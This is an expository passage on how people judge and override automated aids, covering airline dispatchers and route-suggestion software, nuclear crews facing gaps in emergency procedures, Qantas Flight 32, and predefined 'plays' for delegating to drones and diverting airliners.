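Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the prediction model might have been inaccurate for some of these flights, so they had four students watch flights from Los Angeles to Dallas in the summer of 1996. The airline often filed a route north of White Sands, an area of restricted airspace. When traffic managers expected too many aircraft to converge northwest of Dallas, they sent some of the flights back to the FAA's usual southern route.

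The students observed one of these flights, a DC-10, 41 times. The airline filed the northern route about 23 times, and on 16 of those occasions the aircraft ended up going south. On these 16 flights the software had predicted a saving of 3.5%, but the aircraft burned 0.4% more than it would have been expected to burn on the southern route from the start. If the other seven flights saved the full 3.5%, the average result of filing the northern route was

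$$\frac{7 \times 3.5\% - 16 \times 0.4\%}{23} \approx 0.8\%$$

So filing the northern route may still have been worthwhile, but the saving would have been less than a quarter of what the software predicted. A dispatcher who knew this might reasonably have chosen either route. The software's figure did not show that most of the predicted saving depended on traffic.

Experience did not correct the error either. In April 1998 an airline filed the same route 21 times for a morning flight from Chicago to Atlanta. The flight burned an average of 20% more fuel than the uncorrected estimate, and controllers put it in a holding pattern 43% of the time. The airline's dispatchers were "in the loop" for every flight, but they and the airline's software lacked the same information. Smith and colleagues proposed a tool that would show dispatchers such patterns afterwards, and a way for them to ask traffic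 managers about the causes.

### How often dispatchers accept a suggested route

Newer software fills some of that gap. Flyways, made by Airspace Intelligence, combines weather, congestion and other data, and was trained on human dispatchers' past decisions. Alaska Airlines began a six-month trial in mid-2020. Dispatchers accepted 32% of its suggestions, according to Kwon in *Aerospace America*. The airline then licensed the software and calculated that it saved an average of 2.7 minutes per flight between January and September 2022.

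Flyways makes suggestions while a dispatcher is already planning a route, whereas the automatic version of the testbed showed the computer's route first. A dispatcher who has started a plan can compare the suggestion with it, which may make the suggestion easier to reject. The Alaska trial did not test this because no group received suggestions at a different point.

*Efficacy of Scalable Airline-led Contrail Avoidance* (Sankar, Dean and colleagues, 2026) reports an American Airlines trial of routes designed to avoid contrails, the ice clouds that form behind aircraft and can warm the climate. The trial covered eastbound flights from the United States to Europe between January and May 2025. Every two or three weeks, the researchers randomly assigned each pair of cities to the treatment or control group. If a flight's ordinary plan exceeded a threshold for predicted contrail warming, the airline's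 planning software produced a second plan that counted contrails as a cost. In the treatment group, a coloured border marked the flight for the dispatcher, who could release either plan.

Dispatchers released the contrail plan for 190 of 1,232 eligible flights, or 15.4%, and 112 flights flew it as planned. (The paper gives 7.8% as the share that flew it, but 112 out of 1,232 is 9.1%.) Contrails formed along 2.1% of the distance flown by those 112 flights, compared with 5.9% in the control group. If all the flights were about equally long, the 78 that left with a contrail plan but did not follow it formed contrails along roughly 6% of their distance, no better than the control group, so a dispatcher's acceptance of the plan achieved little unless the aircraft flew it.

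The dispatchers gave several reasons for refusing:

- Some plans made the aircraft descend and climb again in mid-flight, which dispatchers and crews preferred to avoid.
- The software's tools for following the organised tracks across the North Atlantic did not work with contrail plans.
- Turbulence made some of the routes unattractive.
- Dispatchers considered fewer contrail plans when they or the crews were busy.

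Dispatchers also took part voluntarily, and they ranked contrails below safety and efficiency. In the published review of *Efficacy of Scalable Airline-led Contrail Avoidance* (2026), the researchers explain that a dispatcher usually looks at only one ordinary plan. Reviewing the contrail plan was therefore extra work, and a busy dispatcher could refuse it without forming an opinion of it.

The 32% is a share of suggestions and the 15% is a share of flights, so the figures don't show that Alaska's dispatchers trusted their software twice as much. Flyways also offered savings that an airline already wants, whereas the contrail plans served a new goal. Skywise (2026), a software vendor, cites preliminary data from the cargo airline Kalitta Air, whose dispatchers compare several computed routes. It reports 2% more available cargo capacity and flights arriving up to 41 minutes faster. These results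 don't show how often dispatchers preferred a route of their own.

### Why the acceptance rate cannot measure judgement

A low acceptance rate could mean that dispatchers are catching bad advice, or that they are throwing away good advice. Let $b$ be the share of suggestions that are bad, $g$ the share of good suggestions that dispatchers accept, and $h$ the share of bad ones that they accept. The overall acceptance rate is

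$$A = (1-b)\,g + b\,h$$

An airline that knows only $A$ has one equation with three unknowns. These four invented airlines each receive 1,000 suggestions and accept 32% of them:

| Airline | Good suggestions accepted | Bad suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Poor software, perfect judgement | 320 of 320 | 0 of 680 |
| Good software, overcautious dispatchers | 320 of 900 | 0 of 100 |
| Good software, choices no better than chance | 288 of 900 | 32 of 100 |
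| Good software, every bad suggestion accepted | 220 of 900 | 100 of 100 |

The problem is worst for a brittle aid, because its bad suggestions are rare. If one suggestion in a hundred is bad, $A$ differs by only one percentage point between dispatchers who catch every bad suggestion and dispatchers who catch none. In the American trial, acceptance varied so widely between dispatchers and between pairs of cities that a one-point difference would not be noticeable.

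Flyways asks dispatchers why they dismissed a suggestion, which helps somewhat. A reply such as "weather" indicates that the dispatcher judged the route rather than lacked time to consider it, though the dispatcher may be wrong about the weather. The software also learns from these responses. If dispatchers keep refusing a kind of route that is good, the software may stop offering it, and the acceptance rate would then rise even though the advice had become worse. Kwon notes that some data have to be filtered out to stop Flyways from merely imitating dispatchers.

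Dispatchers often edit computed plans by hand, so they may change a suggested plan even after accepting it. The display in the American trial showed the contrail regions from above but not in vertical profile, so dispatchers could not easily see why a plan changed altitude. In two or three cases they edited a contrail-avoidance plan so that it went through the region it was meant to avoid. Those flights still counted as having flown the plan as planned.

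To find out whether dispatchers were right to refuse plans, an airline would have to assess routes that nobody flew. Sankar and colleagues assessed unflown routes for flights that left with a contrail plan, comparing the path each flight took with the ordinary plan it would otherwise have had. They used this comparison because accepted flights might have differed from refused ones. Storms, for example, keep dispatchers busy and may also affect where contrails form. They estimated that following the contrail plan cut expected contrail length by 49%. This estimate covers the benefit of accepted plans, but not the turbulence or extra workload that refused plans might have caused.

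An airline could have experienced dispatchers judge a random sample of accepted and refused suggestions against the recorded weather and traffic, without knowing which had been accepted. They would need to judge each suggestion by what was known at the time as well as by what happened later, since a risky gap between two storms sometimes stays open. Because brittle cases are rare, the airline would also have to seek out difficult days.

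Laboratory experiments avoid much of this problem because the researchers know which suggestion is poor. For the pilots in the testbed's automatic group, Case 1 gives an estimate of 0.9 for $g$, and Case 3 gives an estimate of 0.4 for $h$. The samples were small, however, and the two cases involved different storms.

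## When written procedures do not cover the event

Dispatchers and crews who distrust their software can fall back on written procedures, but a procedure is much like an automated plan or a play (a plan whose steps a person and automation share). The procedure's author imagined certain conditions, worked out a response in advance and listed the signs that should tell a user the conditions are present. The author is not there when the event happens, so the user has to judge whether the conditions hold.

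This can go wrong in three ways:

- **No procedure exists**, because nobody foresaw the event.
- **The crew follows the wrong procedure.** Two faults may look alike at first, or the rules for moving between procedures may never lead to the right one.
- **The right procedure stops fitting partway through**, because the situation has changed and a step that was once sensible would now do harm.

Writing more procedures fills gaps, but it also gives crews more chances to choose the wrong one. Better diagnosis at the start helps crews choose, but it doesn't help when a procedure stops fitting later. To catch this, the crew has to keep comparing the next step with what they are trying to achieve.

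In an early study of the problem, *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987) observed technicians using an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules, to diagnose faults in an electromechanical device. The designers expected the technicians to collect data and carry out the program's instructions. But some faults lay outside its rules, some instructions were vague, and technicians made slips that they had to repair. Those who passively followed the program did worse than those who formed their own idea of the fault and steered the program towards it. The technicians also differed in experience, so the active ones may have done better partly because of what they already knew.

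### Nuclear crews whose procedures ran out

When an emergency shuts down a nuclear reactor, the operators must work through detailed emergency procedures in order. Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994), in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, examined whether crews still need their own understanding of what is happening while following the procedures. They designed two emergencies that the procedures would not fully cover and ran them in a training simulator with up to 11 crews at each of two plants. Most crews had four or five people. The researchers analysed 38 cases from video.

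In one emergency, water leaked from the reactor's high-pressure cooling system into a low-pressure system that removes heat after a shutdown. It looked at first like an ordinary leak inside the containment building, so the crews ended up following the procedure for one. At the first plant, this procedure had a step to "identify and isolate the leakage" but no instructions for doing so.

Eight of the 11 crews found a single explanation for all the symptoms. Two others believed there were two separate leaks, and one had only a vague idea that something was wrong with the low-pressure system. All five crews that noticed an early alarm from that system checked its pressure and temperature, although no step required this, and four of them identified the problem early. None of the six crews that missed the alarm identified the problem early (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.015), and four of those six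 found out only when an instructor, playing a worker in another building, phoned them. Delay mattered because once a pipe in the low-pressure system burst, the crew could no longer isolate the leak.

Some of the difference may have been luck. In some runs the alarm sounded up to 30 seconds before the reactor shut down. In others it sounded less than 10 seconds before, when it was easier to miss among the other alarms.

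One crew that missed the alarm recovered without a phone call. Twenty-eight minutes after the shutdown, they reached the step about isolating the leak and spread out the piping diagrams. They first suspected the pump seals, checked that closing the valves there would do no harm, and closed them. The leak continued, so they read the alarm printout and found the alarm they had missed 40 minutes earlier. From that alarm they identified the right system and a valve that might stop the leak.

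Both plants had a separate procedure for this kind of leak. At the first plant, nothing in the procedure for an ordinary leak directed crews to it, and four of the 11 crews consulted it on their own initiative. At the second plant, one step directed crews to switch to it if they found radiation in a neighbouring building, but the researchers timed the event so that the radiation would appear after crews had passed that step. Only one of the nine crews in the analysis met the conditions for switching. Six reached the step too early, and two took a permitted path that bypassed it. Four crews used the separate procedure, most of them on their own initiative. Crews at both plants therefore had trouble getting to the right procedure, and the second plant's switching step did little to help because it worked only if the radiation appeared before crews reached it.

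Five of these nine crews became suspicious because they saw less heat, humidity or pressure inside the containment building than an ordinary leak should have produced, given how fast pressure was falling. A checklist of symptoms that are present would not have prompted this suspicion.

### When a correct procedure would undo the repair

The other emergency was a loss of the water supply that carries heat away from the reactor. At the second plant, crews restored the supply by an unusual route. The rules then required them to return to their previous procedure, but some of its steps would have cut off the water again. Most crews recognised this and skipped those steps. The procedures' developers had warned in a background document that operators would need judgement at this point.

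Crews also had to understand a question's purpose to answer it correctly. In the leak emergency at the first plant, six crews had to answer whether steam pressure was "stable or increasing" while it was falling. A literal "no" would have sent them back to the start of the procedure. But the question was meant to detect a broken steam or water line, and the pressure was falling because the crews were cooling the plant. Five of the six crews treated the pressure as stable and continued, as their training allowed.

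Judgement also failed in some cases. A relief valve was leaking during the loss of water, but two crews at the second plant initially thought their own cooling was causing the effects of the leak, and they decided against starting the emergency injection of water. At the first plant, a caution in the procedure allowed crews to start the injection if conditions got worse. Most did not realise they had this choice and waited until the plant reached a limit for which they had explicit instructions.

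In each scenario, at least one crew had trouble finding the cause and responding to it. Roth and colleagues conclude that procedures reduce the need for operators to diagnose faults themselves but do not remove it. The scenarios are good evidence that gaps in procedures can arise and that most crews can handle them, but they don't show how common the gaps are, since the researchers created them deliberately. The study also had no comparison group that followed every step literally, so it doesn't show how much the crews' own reasoning helped.

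### Familiar emergencies in an unfamiliar form

A crew can know a procedure and still fail to recognise the event it is for. Casner, Geven and Williams tested this with 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator. According to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, all 18 responded correctly to emergencies that matched their training. When the same emergencies occurred in ways that differed from the usual drills, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors.

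The pilots had shown that they knew the correct responses, so ignorance of the procedure cannot explain the errors. In a drill, pilots usually know what is coming and when. The chance that a pilot handles an event correctly has two parts:

$$P(\text{correct}) = P(\text{recognises the event}) \times P(\text{responds correctly once it is recognised})$$

In a predictable drill, pilots almost always recognise the event, so the drill measures only whether they then respond correctly. A pilot who always responds correctly to an event he has recognised, but recognises only seven in ten in flight, would score 100% in the drill and 70% in flight. The result also leaves some doubt about how reliably pilots respond once they recognise the event. If 15% of all such pilots would get a drill wrong, a sample of 18 would still contain no failures about one time in twenty.

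Geven's explanation is that pilots have to learn to recognise an emergency in its many forms, which standard drills do not teach. Another possible cause is surprise. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, warns that startled or surprised pilots may discard well-learned procedures and do the first thing that comes to mind. Pilots who cannot recognise an event need to see more versions of it, while those who panic need practice in regaining composure before acting. Varied, unannounced exercises could help with both, so they are a sensible choice even while the cause is uncertain.

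### Qantas Flight 32

On 4 November 2010, an Airbus A380 with 469 people on board left Singapore for Sydney. About four minutes after take-off, a turbine disc burst in the inner engine on the left wing. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) found that the debris had damaged about 650 wires (*In-flight uncontained engine failure overhead Batam Island, Indonesia*, 2013). The damage affected the hydraulics, electrical power, brakes, flight controls, fuel system and control of the other three engines.

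The A380's central display shows each detected fault and the steps for dealing with it. The display first showed an overheating turbine, then many other messages. The crew had checklists for the individual faults but none for this combination.

The aircraft was controllable and had plenty of fuel, so the crew decided to circle near Singapore while they worked through the messages. They asked air traffic control for about 30 minutes to do this and needed about 50. The captain flew the aircraft, mostly on autopilot, and had the first officer start on the checklists. The second officer went into the cabin to look at the wing and saw that it was leaking fuel. The crew kept reviewing the decision to stay in the air.

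Several checklists depended on equipment that the debris had damaged. When the crew tried to discharge the fire extinguishers in the failed engine, no confirmation appeared on the display. They repeated the steps, still got no confirmation, and moved on. Inspectors later found that one of the two bottles had discharged, but broken wires had disabled the other and the indication for both. The crew had also started to transfer fuel as part of the engine failure procedure. When more fuel messages followed, they decided against further transfers because they did not know whether the fuel system was intact.

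The pilots also missed useful information because there were so many alarms. Cabin crew who had seen the damage made an emergency call to the cockpit, but the pilots mistook its horn for another system warning and cancelled it.

### A landing calculator outside its designed cases

Before landing, the crew used a computer program to calculate how much runway they needed. It multiplied the normal landing distance by a factor for each failed system and added a safety allowance for differences in pilots' technique. The program applied this allowance once for every failed system if the aircraft was at or below its maximum landing weight, but only once in total if it was heavier. A lighter aircraft could therefore appear to need a longer runway than a heavier one.

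If the allowances multiply, the two methods differ by a factor of $c^{\,n-1}$, where $n$ is the number of failed systems and $c$ is the allowance expressed as a multiplier. For a hypothetical allowance of 5% and nine failures, the factor is $1.05^8 \approx 1.48$, so the calculated distance would fall by about a third as the aircraft's weight crossed the limit.

The crew first entered the maximum landing weight and nine failed systems. The calculated distance exceeded the 4,000-metre runway, so the program returned "no result". They then entered the actual weight, 41 tonnes higher, and the program calculated that they could land with 100 metres to spare. The aircraft stopped about 150 metres from the end. Airbus later estimated that 2,300 metres would have been enough if the crew had used maximum braking throughout. If they had accepted "no result" as final, they might have kept a damaged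 aircraft in the air longer while looking for another runway.

On the ground, one of the left engines would not shut down, while fuel leaked from the wing and the brakes were very hot. The airport fire service had no procedure for this. The crew and engineers tried several methods without success, and firefighters stopped the engine with foam about three hours after landing. The passengers had left by stairs on the right side, with cabin crew ready to use the escape slides if conditions got worse.

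### What one successful flight can show

The ATSB found that the crew of Flight 32 followed standard procedures and worked as a competent team. They completed the checklists but departed from the expected actions where they had a specific reason to doubt the equipment.

The flight cannot show that the crew's approach was the best one. Nobody knows what would have happened if they had landed after 15 minutes, and Airbus's later simulator tests examined the aircraft's handling rather than the crew's response to the messages. The cockpit also held five pilots instead of the normal three, because two senior captains were on board for a check and training exercise. The weather was good, and the autopilot worked for most of the flight. Three pilots in a storm might have had to leave some checklists unfinished.

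Some evidence about the crew's reasoning is also lost. The cockpit voice recorder kept only the last two hours of audio, and nobody could shut it off on the ground, so it recorded over the engine failure and the discussions that followed. Investigators had flight data and the crew's recollections, but people who know that a flight ended well may remember their decisions as clearer than they were.

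### When departing from the procedure is the mistake

The engine failure on Flight 32 began with people not following procedures. An oil pipe cracked because Rolls-Royce made part of its wall too thin. The ATSB found that factory staff considered it acceptable not to report defects they thought minor. In 2009 an engineer noticed that pipes already in service might be too thin, and the company approved their continued use. Its rules required the chief engineer and a quality director to consent, but nobody asked either of them. Some manufacturing procedures were also ambiguous, so better compliance might not have been enough.

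Deviating from procedures can do harm much faster in a cockpit. In December 1994 a commuter aircraft crashed near Raleigh-Durham airport in North Carolina, killing both pilots and 13 passengers. An ignition light had come on during the approach, and the captain wrongly concluded that an engine had failed. US investigators found that he then did not follow the procedures for engine failure, single-engine approach or stall recovery. Following those procedures might have kept the aircraft flying safely despite his misdiagnosis.

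Procedures protect crews because most events are ones their authors foresaw. Suppose crews meet 1,000 abnormal events and the procedure fits 950 of them. Crews who use their own judgement notice 30 of the 50 misfits, but they also abandon some procedures that were right:

| How crews act | Good procedures abandoned | Unsuitable procedures followed | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the procedure | 0 of 950 | 50 of 50 | 50 |
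| Use judgement, and wrongly reject 10% of good procedures | 95 of 950 | 20 of 50 | 115 |
| Use judgement, and wrongly reject 2% of good procedures | 19 of 950 | 20 of 50 | 39 |

These numbers are invented, but they show that crews must avoid rejecting good procedures as well as notice unsuitable ones. In this example, judgement reduces the number of errors only if crews wrongly reject fewer than about 3% of good procedures. If following an unsuitable procedure did ten times as much harm as abandoning a good one, crews could reject up to about 32% of good procedures and still do less harm overall. A rule such as "use your judgement" is therefore hard to assess without knowing how often crews are wrong when they think a procedure doesn't fit. The nuclear study is somewhat reassuring because many of its crews looked for possible harm before taking an action that was not in the procedure.

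### Training pilots to comply and to adapt

Mohrmann (2026), in *Why we need more showers in the aircraft*, argues that airlines now expect pilots to follow procedures closely on almost every flight, yet solve problems creatively in a rare event that nobody foresaw. In Mohrmann's view, these skills are nearly opposite and heavy use of the first weakens the second, so airlines cannot assume that a pilot who follows procedures well will adapt when necessary.

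Mohrmann's proposal, called Airmanship 2.0, keeps procedures but makes them part of a broader effort to understand the situation. Pilots should start by assuming that they do not yet understand what is happening, and switch to the prescribed response once they recognise the event. Mohrmann reasons that mistaking a simple event for an unclear one is safer than the reverse. Pilots would need to accept that unforeseen events happen, regulate their stress and attention, and remember that their understanding of how the aircraft works rests on assumptions.

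The order suits an event like Flight 32, where the crew had time. It is less obviously right for an engine failure during take-off, when a pilot has seconds to act and treating a simple event as unclear could be the more dangerous error. The proposal works in such cases only if pilots recognise the event almost immediately, which again depends on how well they have practised doing so.

There is still little evidence for this kind of training. Mohrmann reports tentative signs from a case study that mindfulness training helped pilots respond to ambiguous situations. It is plausible that compliance erodes adaptability, but a simpler explanation, which is hard to rule out, is that pilots adapt badly because they rarely practise adapting. If lack of practice is the cause, airlines could change the exercises without changing how pilots think about their role.

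The evidence for changing the exercises is more direct. In one simulator experiment, pilots who had trained with unpredictable and varied scenarios handled a later unexpected event better than pilots whose training was predictable. The two groups did not differ significantly on the control tests, so the varied training did not appear to weaken ordinary skills. Instructors could also explain the purpose of each step, which the nuclear crews needed to know when they reached the question about steam pressure. Such training is separate from practice in flying by hand, a skill that pilots can also lose.

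## When no predefined play fits the event

A crew working through a checklist carries out each step itself, so it has a chance to notice when a step no longer makes sense. With a play, a person calls a predefined plan by name and software fills in many of the details, so the play can stop fitting the event at a step nobody is monitoring.

Most of the research on plays concerns drones. According to Miller, Funk and colleagues (2002), in *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams*, the military drones then flying over Afghanistan reportedly needed four or five controllers each. DARPA, the US military's research agency, wanted one person to control five or more drones. Nobody can steer five aircraft by joystick at once, so the researchers borrowed an idea from team sports, where a captain names a play and the players work out their own movements. NASA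 has also built plays for diverting airliners.

### What a play contains

A play has a goal and a limited range of ways to reach it. In Miller and colleagues' example, a team of drones making a ground attack must fly in, attack the target and fly out. The team may also suppress the enemy's air defences, but only by one of three methods, which are artillery support, a decoy or an auxiliary attack. The aircraft must take off first, and they may assemble before heading for the target. The person must supply the target, but the software can choose the route.

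These choices alone allow eight outlines of the attack, because the aircraft either assemble or don't, and in each case there are four ways to deal with the defences, counting doing nothing. Routes and timings multiply the possibilities. But the operator could not use this play to jam an air-defence radar, even if that were the best response, because jamming is not among the three methods.

A play differs from a bare goal because it also limits how the goal can be reached. Miller (2014), in *Trust and Delegation*, gives the example of the "Hail Mary" in American football, in which several players run far downfield and the quarterback throws a long pass to one of them. The play has endless variations, and a captain who calls it without further instructions accepts any of them. Running with the ball would not be a Hail Mary, even if it gained as much ground.

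The designers also decide how much detail a person can control. In one system the operator might be able to set an aircraft's speed, while in another the most detailed command might be to move to a position, with the software calculating the speed. If an event called for flying the same route more slowly, the operator could do that through a play only in the first system.

Plays save a lot of work when they fit the event. Suppose one drone marks a target with a laser and another fires at it. With separate tools, the operator arms the laser, marks the target, sends its coordinates to the armed drone, switches to that drone, arms the missile and fires. With a play for this attack, the operator selects the play and fires. In a simulation, operators reacted faster with plays than with separate tools and reported less workload. *A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance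 in Human Supervision* (2005) gave earlier evidence of this benefit in a study of people supervising up to eight simulated robots.

### From the call to the finished task

Several layers of software turn the operator's call into the aircraft's movements. A planning program checks whether the request is feasible and expands it into a complete plan. A second program adjusts the plan moment by moment during the flight, and ordinary control software then moves the aircraft. The table shows one ground attack passing through these layers, with invented examples of what could go wrong.

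| Stage | What happens | How the play can fail to fit |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the play | The operator calls a ground attack | The operator has misread the event, or no play has the right goal |
| Giving the settings | The operator enters map square H6 and assigns all aircraft | The target has moved, or the play has no setting for what matters most |
| Planning | The software chooses a route and fills in the remaining steps | A new missile battery is missing from its map |
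| Reviewing | The operator looks over the plan, if there is time | The display doesn't show the assumption that is wrong |
| Flying | The software adjusts the plan as conditions change | The situation needs a change larger than the software can make |
| Finishing | The aircraft attack and fly out | Every step is complete, but the target had already left |

A careful check at the planning stage doesn't remove the danger. Miller and colleagues' system diagram labels the planner's output "provably correct plans", but the proof covers only the software's model. The map in that model may be out of date, just as the forecast could be wrong in the Flight Planning Testbed.

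### Full fits, partial fits and missing plays

A non-optimal play environment is a situation in which no available play fits the event, or only a poorly fitting one exists. A play fits fully if every plan it permits would handle the event acceptably, since the software can then pick any of them. It fits partially if only some of those plans are acceptable. A play can also fit so poorly that every plan it permits is unacceptable.

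A hypothetical play for an airliner with a sick passenger finds open airports within 30 minutes whose runways exceed a set length, selects the nearest, and prepares the route for the crew to approve.

| Fit | Situation |
|---|---|
| Full | All five airports that meet the play's conditions have a suitable hospital nearby |
| Partial | Only two of the five have one |
| None | The only airport near a suitable hospital has a runway just below the play's limit, though long enough for this lightly loaded aircraft |
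| No play with the right goal | The crew need to stay in the air while they work through many faults, as the crew of Flight 32 did, but every play ends in landing as soon as possible |

The partial fit is probably the most deceptive of these, because the play may still give a good result. If an airport's distance is unrelated to whether it has a hospital, the nearest airport will be suitable 40% of the time. A crew that added a hospital to the conditions would always get a suitable airport, but only if the play had that setting and someone thought to use it. When the play doesn't fit at all, adding conditions can't help, because they only narrow a set that contains no acceptable airport. The crew would have to relax the runway limit or plan the diversion another way.

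Whether a play fits can also change after it is called. An airport can drop out of the set $G$ when its runway closes or other diverted flights fill its stands. Unless the software has that information, it will continue the play unchanged.

The number of events that fit no play depends partly on how large the plays are. In *Human Autonomy Integration*, Shively describes a delivery drone with several levels of command. At the highest level, a person might tell it to reroute around high winds. At a lower level, they might change the delivery point, and below that, move the drone 25 feet to the left before it drops the package. Manual control is for abnormal events. If the package is about to land in a pond, none of the large plays fits, but the small correction solves the problem.

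### The assumptions that a play leaves out

A human colleague told to find an airport for a sick passenger would probably think of hospitals without a reminder. Miller calls this unspoken knowledge a "backplane", the shared rules, priorities and expectations that people use to interpret an instruction. For example, a quarterback who can't get the pass away may run with the ball instead. The captain didn't call that play, but everyone on the team knows that the aim is to gain ground.

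Software has only the background rules that its designers gave it. Some drones, for example, return to a set point when they lose the control signal, and some systems alert the operator when fuel falls to the level needed to get home. Miller proposes connecting such rules to the plays, so that the software warns the operator before starting a play that would use up the fuel reserve.

This would catch some poor fits with little effort, but someone must think of hospitals before they can write a rule about them. Miller accepts that in any moderately complex system, explicit instructions and background rules will interact with unexpected results.

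Miller treats delegation as a kind of contract, under which a subordinate who stays within the instructions is not to blame if they are bad. That is a reasonable way to judge whether the software did its job, but it leaves a gap in safety. The job of noticing a bad call falls to the person who has just made it, and who called the play partly to be free for other work.

### Four ways that having plays might hurt

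An operator who has no play for an event is not necessarily worse off than one who never had plays. If the manual controls are still available, plays only add options, which the operator can ignore. Any harm must then come from a change in what the operator notices, decides or can still do, and this could plausibly happen in four ways.

Complacency would make the operator slow to notice that a play has stopped working, even if it was the right one to call. Someone who has watched a play run well 50 times may look away during the 51st, especially with four other aircraft to supervise, and notice the failure several minutes later than others would have.

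Expectations have their effect earlier, when the operator decides what kind of event is happening. A person who uses a playbook daily may start to sort every event into one of its categories. An airliner crew with plays for storms, sick passengers and closed airports might treat a strange smell as a passenger problem because that is the closest match. The Boeing 747 pilots who struggled with familiar emergencies in unfamiliar forms may have had a similar difficulty, although they were using drills rather than a playbook.

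Lost practice affects performance only after the operator has recognised that the play doesn't fit and taken over. An operator using the play performs only the last of the six actions in the laser attack, which is firing. If the play is unavailable, the operator may know precisely what to do and still be slow or clumsy at the other five. This loss takes time to develop. An experiment that trains people in the morning and tests them in the afternoon provides little evidence about it, because everyone's manual practice is equally recent.

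An operator with automation bias follows the play despite evidence against it. A play is quick to call, and the operator may assume it is suitable because it is on the menu. The operator might also take the lack of a warning as a sign that the play fits, when the software has no rule for the problem. The pilots who accepted the eastern route through the Texas storms were shown a computer's proposal, whereas an operator chooses which play to call. Making that choice might encourage the operator to think more about whether the play fits, or might make the play harder to abandon.

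These routes call for different remedies. Better alerts could help a complacent operator, and regular manual practice could help one who had forgotten the manual controls, but neither remedy would fix the other problem. Researchers cannot tell the routes apart if they record only whether people eventually succeeded. They also need to measure when each person noticed the problem, what they thought it was, and how long the manual work took.

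Plays may also help with events they don't cover, because an operator who spends less effort on routine work has more attention left for them. The lower workload in the simulations makes this credible. The overall effect could therefore be good or bad, and we can't tell which by reasoning about human weaknesses.

### Telling harm from a lost benefit

People with plays will usually do worse on an event that fits no play than on one that does. That comparison can't show that plays cause harm, because unusual events may be harder for everybody. The right comparison is with people who face the same unusual event and have never had plays. These invented error rates show why:

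| Operators | Errors when a play fits | Errors when no play fits |
|---|---|---|
| Never had plays | 20% | 30% |
| Have plays, and the benefit disappears | 10% | 30% |
| Have plays, and they do harm | 10% | 40% |
| Have plays, and the spare attention helps | 10% | 25% |

In all three groups with plays, errors at least double when the play no longer fits the event. Readers can tell which group has been harmed only from the first row.

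Findings of no difference also need careful interpretation. The first misfit surprises participants and puts them on guard, so each person provides roughly one good observation. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in errors from 30% to 40% would require about 360 people per group. With 20 per group, the error rate would have to rise from 30% to above 70% for the same chance of detection. Response times provide more information per person, so small studies are better at detecting delays than rare mistakes, though the rare mistakes may matter more to an airline or air force.

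### Pilots who delegated to teams of drones

Heilemann, Lindner and Schulte (2021), in *Experimental evaluation of tasking and teaming design patterns for human delegation*, tested a related design with German Air Force pilots in a fast-jet simulator. The pilot commanded unmanned aircraft from the cockpit and could give a task to one aircraft or to a whole team. For a team task, planning software worked out what each aircraft had to do, much as it does when someone calls a large play.

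Delegating to a team was faster and left less room for error than delegating to aircraft one at a time, but in some situations the pilots needed to command individual aircraft. This is good evidence that large plays don't cover everything, even for experts, and that people need a way to bypass them. We would need a comparison with pilots who had only ever commanded single aircraft to tell whether having team tasks available made the pilots handle those situations worse. The pilots also reported very high trust in the drones, which is welcome if the drones are reliable but could allow complacency to develop.

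A stronger warning comes from an older design, in which software on board up to five aircraft negotiated how to divide a complex team task among them. Heilemann and colleagues report that this much autonomy weakened pilots' awareness of the situation and their control over it, and caused complacency. The newer design puts the planning in one place, next to the pilot, partly to make it easier to follow. So how a team divides its work seems to matter, as well as how much work the pilot hands over. The complacency in the older design suggests a risk for plays, but it is not a measured failure on an event that no play covered.

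Giving operators access to lower levels of control can also reduce performance. Heilemann and colleagues cite research on swarms, large groups of simple vehicles that coordinate through local rules, in which performance fell when people intervened directly in those rules. They therefore give the pilot a single point of command for the whole swarm. If a swarm play fits badly, the operator may have no practical way to take over ten or more vehicles one by one, even if manual control is possible in principle. The argument that plays only add options then no longer holds.

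### When the operator cannot go around the plan

A NASA experiment that Shively describes indicates more clearly what happens when an interface leaves out direct control. Drone pilots responded to air traffic control instructions using one of three interfaces. The first let them change the flight only by editing a route of waypoints, the second gave them an autopilot with quick inputs, and the third gave them a stick and throttle.

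Pilots who could only edit waypoints did significantly worse on every part of the response that the researchers measured, and took longer overall to comply. Much of the delay may have come from the difficulty of converting a controller's instruction to turn at once into points on a map. Pilots using the autopilot complied faster than those with waypoints, even though the autopilot also automated the flying. Having a quick way to express the change seems to have mattered more than how much of the flying the computer did.

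The experiment supports the point only by analogy, because waypoints are not plays and a badly designed editor could produce the same delay. But it does show people doing worse than others who had other controls, which the German experiment does not. Together, the two experiments make a fairly strong case against plays that replace every other form of control, but a much weaker one against plays that leave those controls in place. Plays of the second kind almost certainly lose their benefit outside the designed cases, since a play that doesn't fit can't save any work. Whether they do actual harm depends on whether the four effects outweigh the attention that plays free up.

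The manual alternative must also be good enough to use. Shively mentions a drone control station where turning on the autopilot took 22 keystrokes. Almost any play would compare well with that station in an experiment, and an operator whose play had just failed would lose time entering commands while the aircraft kept flying.

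## Adjusting a play to the situation

When a play only partly fits an event, the operator may be able to adjust it instead of dropping it. Play tailoring means changing a play's settings, limits or steps before or while it runs. If tailoring works, a dozen plays can handle many more than a dozen events. NASA built play tailoring into a ground station that helps airliners divert, and tested it with dispatchers and pilots.

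The station was part of NASA's research on flying airliners with fewer pilots. *Application of Human-Autonomy Teaming (HAT) Patterns to Reduced Crew Operations (RCO)*, by Shively, Brandt and colleagues, describes a domestic flight with one pilot on board. A dispatcher, helped by software, takes over some of the missing co-pilot's work while following many other flights. If one flight gets into serious trouble, a ground pilot joins it and can fly it remotely.

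### From an alert to a new destination

Brandt, Lachter and colleagues, in *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*, set out how the operator of the ground station diverts a flight:

1. Software monitors up to 30 aircraft and alerts the operator to problems such as a storm on the route, a closed destination or a system failure. Sometimes the pilot calls first.
2. If the flight has to divert, the operator calls one of 13 plays, such as "Medical Emergency".
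3. The play starts the Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner, a program that ranks diversion airports, and loads the weights that the designers chose for that type of event.
4. A checklist appears, with the operator's tasks in white and the software's in blue.
5. The operator compares the recommended airports in a table, and can move sliders to change the weights and get new recommendations.
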